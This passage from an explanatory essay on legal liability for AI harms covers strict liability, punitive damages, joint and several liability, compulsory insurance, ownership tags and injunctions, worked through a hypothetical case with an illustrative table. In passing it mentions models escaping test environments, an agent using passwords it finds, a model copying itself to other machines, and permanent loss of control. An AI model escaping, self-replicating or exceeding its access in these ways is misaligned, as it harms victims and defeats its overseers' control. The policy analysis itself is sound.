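If Lindqvist always paid, Dunmore would have less reason to limit its card. The Rhode Island and New York approach avoids this by keeping negligent users and intermediaries liable. In Kuiper's case, Tarbox left out an obvious block and Dunmore allowed an open browser. Both were arguably negligent, so Lindqvist would probably pay nothing under that approach.

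That preserves Tarbox's and Dunmore's reasons to be careful, but it also gives Lindqvist a reason to look for someone else's mistake in every case, and few deployments are perfect, so it will usually find one. Kuiper would then face an argument over whether Dunmore took reasonable care, the kind of dispute strict liability was supposed to avoid. A better rule for victims would let Kuiper recover from Lindqvist first and leave Lindqvist to pursue the others, since Lindqvist has more lawyers than Kuiper and already holds some of the logs.

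#### What if the developer can't pay?

Strict liability also stops working when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose each escape of a model from a test environment has a one in 1,000 chance of causing €500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay at most €50 billion. The expected damage is €500 million per escape, but the developer can expect to pay only €50 million, so strict liability does not cover the other €450 million.

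Weil suggests that courts consider punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when the actual harm was small but the conduct risked something far worse. In this example, a court could add about €450 million to the award after one of the 999 escapes that did little damage, which would give the developer a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe. But the amount depends on a probability nobody knows. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the right addition would be €4.5 million, and experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit could easily disagree by that much.

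### When one of the liable companies is bankrupt

Joint and several liability means that a victim can collect the whole loss from any of the companies liable for it. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares from them, if they have the money. In a simplified example without Tarbox, suppose a court decides that Dunmore is 75% responsible for Kuiper's €600,000 loss and Lindqvist 25%, making their shares €450,000 and €150,000. Dunmore is insolvent, and Kuiper can get only €60,000 from it.

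| Rule | Dunmore pays | Lindqvist pays | Kuiper bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | €60,000 | €150,000 | €390,000 |
| Joint and several liability | €60,000 | €540,000 | Nothing |
| Deployer dismissed because the developer can pay | Nothing | €600,000 | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, a provider with a quarter of the responsibility pays 90% of the loss. That seems harsh on Lindqvist, but the alternative leaves most of the loss with Kuiper, which did much less to cause it. The rule matters only when someone can't pay. If Dunmore were solvent, Lindqvist could recover €450,000 from it, and each company would end up paying its own share.

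Joint and several liability also gives Lindqvist a reason to care about its customers' finances. Lindqvist might require system providers to sell only to insured firms, which would protect people like Kuiper, or it might refuse to supply small firms. It could also use its contract with Tarbox to pass the cost down the supply chain. None of this helps Kuiper unless it can first show that Lindqvist is liable. If Kuiper can't prove that Lindqvist was negligent and no strict liability rule applies, it gets only Dunmore's €60,000.

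California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, but each defendant pays only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. Blackburn's draft would apply joint and several liability to developers and deployers who had both contributed to a harm. The last row of the table is based on the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says the act would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Dismissal would spare small customers the cost of a long lawsuit, but a careless deployer would lose much of its financial reason to improve.

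### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers of frontier models to carry liability insurance, so that victims could collect even when a judgment exceeded a company's own assets. He would start the requirement when a company begins using a model internally, or perhaps earlier, because rules that apply only on release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

The same requirement could apply to companies like Tarbox. If Tarbox has €2 million in assets and must carry €50 million of cover, the most its victims could recover rises from €2 million to €52 million. Whether insurance also makes Tarbox more careful depends on the premium. Suppose the yearly chance of a €50 million claim is 0.4% if the agent can use any password it finds, and 0.1% if Tarbox blocks this. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is €200,000 without the block and €50,000 with it. A block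 that costs €30,000 a year would then be worth adding.

If the insurer charged everyone €100,000 because it couldn't tell which companies had the block, Tarbox would pay for the block and save nothing on its premium. So insurers would need access to products and test results, and few can yet judge either. Even a well-informed insurer would struggle with a flaw that affected all of a model's users at once.

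Insurance also needs someone to buy it. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to the animals of medieval English law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. Dogs, whether safe or dangerous, had owners who could be held responsible for them, while foxes and wolves had none. The three want dangerous AI systems to carry digital tags that identify the owner and what the system may do. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests industry-funded insurance pools or government compensation funds.

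Tags would help trace attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which reconstructed more than 17,000 events without discovering whose model was responsible. But a tag is useful only if it stays attached to the agent, and it might not if someone steals the model or the model copies itself to another machine.

### Harm that money can't undo

Compensation can make up for Kuiper's lost sales, but not for deaths. After a permanent loss of control, there might be no working court and no company left to pay. Liability can help with that kind of harm only by making companies more careful beforehand, and it does so unreliably. Once damages would bankrupt a company, increasing them adds no deterrence, and managers who expect to leave before a case reaches court may care less about its outcome.

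Criminal penalties can apply to people who have little to fear from a company's bankruptcy. Murphy described his bill as threatening the heads of large AI companies with prison, and Dickinson Wright points out that Florida's attorney general has filed a civil suit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. But criminal law usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, though recklessness is sometimes enough. Lawyers on a panel that Keith covered warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent merely because its agent broke the law.

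Court orders are better suited to irreversible harm because courts can issue them before the harm happens. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved, and attorneys general could seek orders against operators and developers under the Hawley–Murphy bill. However, to issue such an order, a judge has to predict a danger from evidence that mostly belongs to the developer, and plaintiffs usually sue after the first incident. Weil doesn't rely on liability alone and accepts that lawmakers could also require companies to deal with risks before they deploy a model.
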